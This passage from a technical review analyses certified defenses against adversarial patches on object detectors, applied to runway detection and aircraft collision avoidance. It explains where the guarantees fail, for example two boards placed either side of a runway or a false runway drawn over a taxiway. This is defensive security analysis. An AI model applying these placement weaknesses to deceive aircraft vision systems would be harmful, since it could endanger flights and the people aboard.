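Xiang and colleagues report IoU results for far-patches only. When the patch is on the object or close to it, the mask usually cuts off part of the object, and a box around the remainder has too low an IoU. In a 1,024-pixel image with 30 lines per axis, a suitable mask is guaranteed only if a patch beside the runway is at least about 85 pixels away from it. Those 85 pixels cover 575 metres on the ground when the aircraft is 6,000 metres out, and 96 metres when it is 1,000 metres out. The guarantee is also too weak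 for the corner network, because a box can have an IoU of 0.6 while containing only 60% of the runway and missing two of its corners.

### Runways and aircraft that are not there

A patch can also make a detector report an object that does not exist. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a physical patch that adds false stop signs to a detector's output. Schönborn (2020), in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, searched the output of an image generator for pictures that detectors misidentified as known objects. The pictures fooled more than one detector and worked in the physical world.

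Proofs that a patch cannot hide an object do not rule out false detections. ObjectSeeker keeps every box from the base detector, including false ones, and running the detector on half-images gives the attacker more chances to add others. At the same confidence threshold, ObjectSeeker can therefore report more false objects than the undefended detector, but never fewer.

A false runway drawn over a parallel taxiway could line the aircraft up with the taxiway, and the consistency check would not catch it if the attacker drew the runway's proportions correctly. The real runway's certificate may still hold, because it guarantees only that the list of boxes includes one touching the real runway. The landing software could still choose a different box.

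Falsely detecting an intruder could cause a needless turn, perhaps towards terrain or another aircraft. This is usually less serious than missing a real intruder, but an attacker can easily cause false detections repeatedly, and a pilot who has had several false warnings may ignore a real one.

Xiang and Mittal propose cropping the image to each detected box and passing the crop to a second, robust classifier. If the classifier returns "background", the system drops the box. They expect this to work when the patch fills only a small part of the false box. When the patch fills most of it, they consider the error acceptable, because the detector has correctly located the patch and a patch has no true class. That reasoning doesn't suit collision avoidance, where an "aircraft" box around a poster can still make the aircraft carrying the detector turn. Xiang and colleagues suggest a similar filter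 for ObjectSeeker. Both papers present the filter as an empirical defense, without proof.

Such a filter can also invalidate the proof against hiding. Suppose the patch creates an image-sized "runway" box that removes all the masked boxes. The classifier then labels the whole image "background", and the filter drops the last remaining box. Filtering the base boxes before the removal step would avoid this failure.

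No single-image defense can reject a patch that is a convincing picture of an aircraft without also rejecting a real aircraft that looks the same. The picture needn't be detailed, because a light aircraft 1 kilometre away covers only about 23 by 6 pixels.

### More than one patch

An attacker who can put up one board with a patch on it can probably put up two. If the boards appear on either side of the runway in the image, at the same height, any of ObjectSeeker's masks that hides both also hides the runway. Hiding both patches while keeping the runway visible requires two masks at once, one from the left and one from the right.

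Xiang and colleagues tested this by combining every pair from a set of 40 masks, equivalent to ten lines per axis. Many pairs duplicate each other or hide the whole image. With $k$ lines per axis, $5k^2 + 3k$ different masked images remain, which is 530 for ten lines and 4,590 for thirty. At about 19 milliseconds per run, thirty lines would take almost a minute and a half per image on one graphics card. Zheng and colleagues point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of patches, and their comparison includes no three-patch results for either certified defense.

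The test used 200 VOC images and two patches that each covered 0.5% of the image. Certified recall was 51.7% for far-patches, 24.6% for close-patches and 5.1% for over-patches, with no loss of clean AP. There are hundreds of billions of ways to place two patches in an image of 600 by 1,000 pixels, so Xiang and colleagues checked only one in 2,500 of them. An object that passed could still be vulnerable at a position they skipped, so the three figures are upper estimates of the true certified recall for those images and masks.

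An exact check looks feasible because a patch's position matters only in determining which strips between the lines it touches. With ten lines per axis, a patch of this size touches one or two of the eleven strips in each direction, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 cases for one patch and about 97,000 for two.

For DetectorGuard, Xiang and Mittal simulated a perfect ordinary detector on 50 VOC images and checked one in 16 pairs of positions. Over-patch certified recall was 5.0% with two 16-by-16-pixel patches and 8.7% with one 32-by-32-pixel patch, although the two small patches have half the area of the large one. Far-patch certified recall was 27.3% in both cases. They argue that several patches must be close together, and close to the object, to do much more harm than one, so a proof for a single larger patch could cover them all. This works for two stickers side by side but fails for boards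 on either side of a runway, because a single patch that covered both boards would also cover the runway.

Classifiers do much better against two patches. PatchCleanser certified 89.2% of 500 ImageNette images against two patches that each covered 1% of the image, and *PatchCURE* (2023) also reports useful robustness against two patches on ImageNet. But a classifier only has to get one label right, and the objects in these photographs are usually large.

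### Evidence from many frames

Each certificate covers one frame. Xiang and Mittal suggest that combining several frames could protect an object that has a certificate in only some of them, but they leave this to future work. Lyu and colleagues do the same for CertMask.

With 30 lines per axis, the geometry allows ObjectSeeker to certify a runway 1,000 metres away against a 10-metre board in about 45% of the runway's positions relative to the lines. From one frame to the next, the runway may hardly move. But the system could shift the lines by a random amount in each frame, since the proof works for any set of lines. If the detector recognised the runway whenever the geometry allowed it, the chance of at least one certified frame in ten would be

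$$1 - 0.55^{10} \approx 99.7\%.$$

Nobody has tested this, and real detectors will do worse.

The result also depends on how many detections the software requires before it accepts an object. Requiring several is a common way to suppress false detections, and it means that a patch that creates false objects has to succeed repeatedly. In the same calculation, the chance of at least three certified frames in ten is 90%, but the chance of at least five is only 50%. A stricter rule therefore protects better against false runways but less well against patches that hide real ones.

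Movement helps defend against some patches. A sheet on the ground hides an intruder only while the two line up in the image, and a drone carrying a panel has to stay on the line of sight. A board beside the runway also becomes easier to mask separately as the aircraft approaches.

Other patches move with the target or the camera. A panel painted on an intruder covers the same part of that aircraft in every frame, and a board on the threshold stays in the same place on the runway. A sticker on the lens cover is worse, since it affects the same pixels throughout the flight. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a patch that can hide every object in a scene, including moving ones, without overlapping any of them, as long as the patch stays still relative to the camera. If one frame fails because of such a patch, the next 800 may fail too, and combining them adds almost no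 protection.

The strength of a real patch varies with distance and viewing angle. In physical tests with printed patches, Zheng and colleagues found that AP for people rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased to 9 metres. The defenses did worst when the camera was within 30° of facing the patch directly. On a landing approach, a board facing the flight path stays within that range throughout, so defenders cannot rely on a change of angle to weaken the patch.

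### Responding to an alert

Recovery lets the flight continue but can leave the crew unaware of an attack. An alert reveals a problem but leaves a person or another system to solve it. Xiang and colleagues sort defenses by whether they recover or alert and whether they guarantee IoA or IoU. Their table has no method that guarantees its output will be either a box with a high IoU or an alert. For landing, such a guarantee could be more useful than a certified box in the wrong place, and it should be easier to achieve than full recovery.

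One response to an alert during landing is a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away and tries again. Pilots train for it, it doesn't require the camera to find the runway, and it gives the crew time to check other instruments. But it uses fuel, and a board beside the runway will still be there on the next attempt. An attacker who only wants to close the runway just needs a patch that triggers alerts. In the earlier example based on DetectorGuard's KITTI rate, going around after every run of false alerts would also mean abandoning roughly one landing in twelve. Methods that certify more by accepting more false alerts, as Zhou and colleagues do for classifiers, would lead to more abandoned landings.

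Xiang and Mittal suggest that a self-driving car could hand control back to the driver. A pilot with a clear view has a good chance of seeing a runway that a patch has hidden from a neural network. Handing over control doesn't help in fog or on an aircraft with no pilot aboard, and the pilot may have little time to react. An aircraft 590 metres from the threshold at 70 metres per second reaches it in 8.4 seconds. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* notes that the industry is moving towards single-pilot operations, which would leave fewer people to take over.

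Switching to another sensor is quicker. A printed pattern doesn't affect satellite navigation or the radio beams of an Instrument Landing System, so switching to either is the strongest option while it still works. A second camera elsewhere on the aircraft would be unaffected by a sticker on the first camera's lens, but both cameras would see the same board on the ground. Running a different detector on the second camera may not help enough, because patches designed for one detector often work on others.

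A collision-avoidance system should keep its boxes when it raises an alert. DetectorGuard returns none, so it discards the position of any intruder that the ordinary detector has found. In ObjectSeeker's output, a merged box with no base box near it may mean that something has hidden an object from the ordinary detector. A collision-avoidance system could treat that box as a real aircraft and turn away from it, while a landing system could treat it as a reason to distrust the camera.
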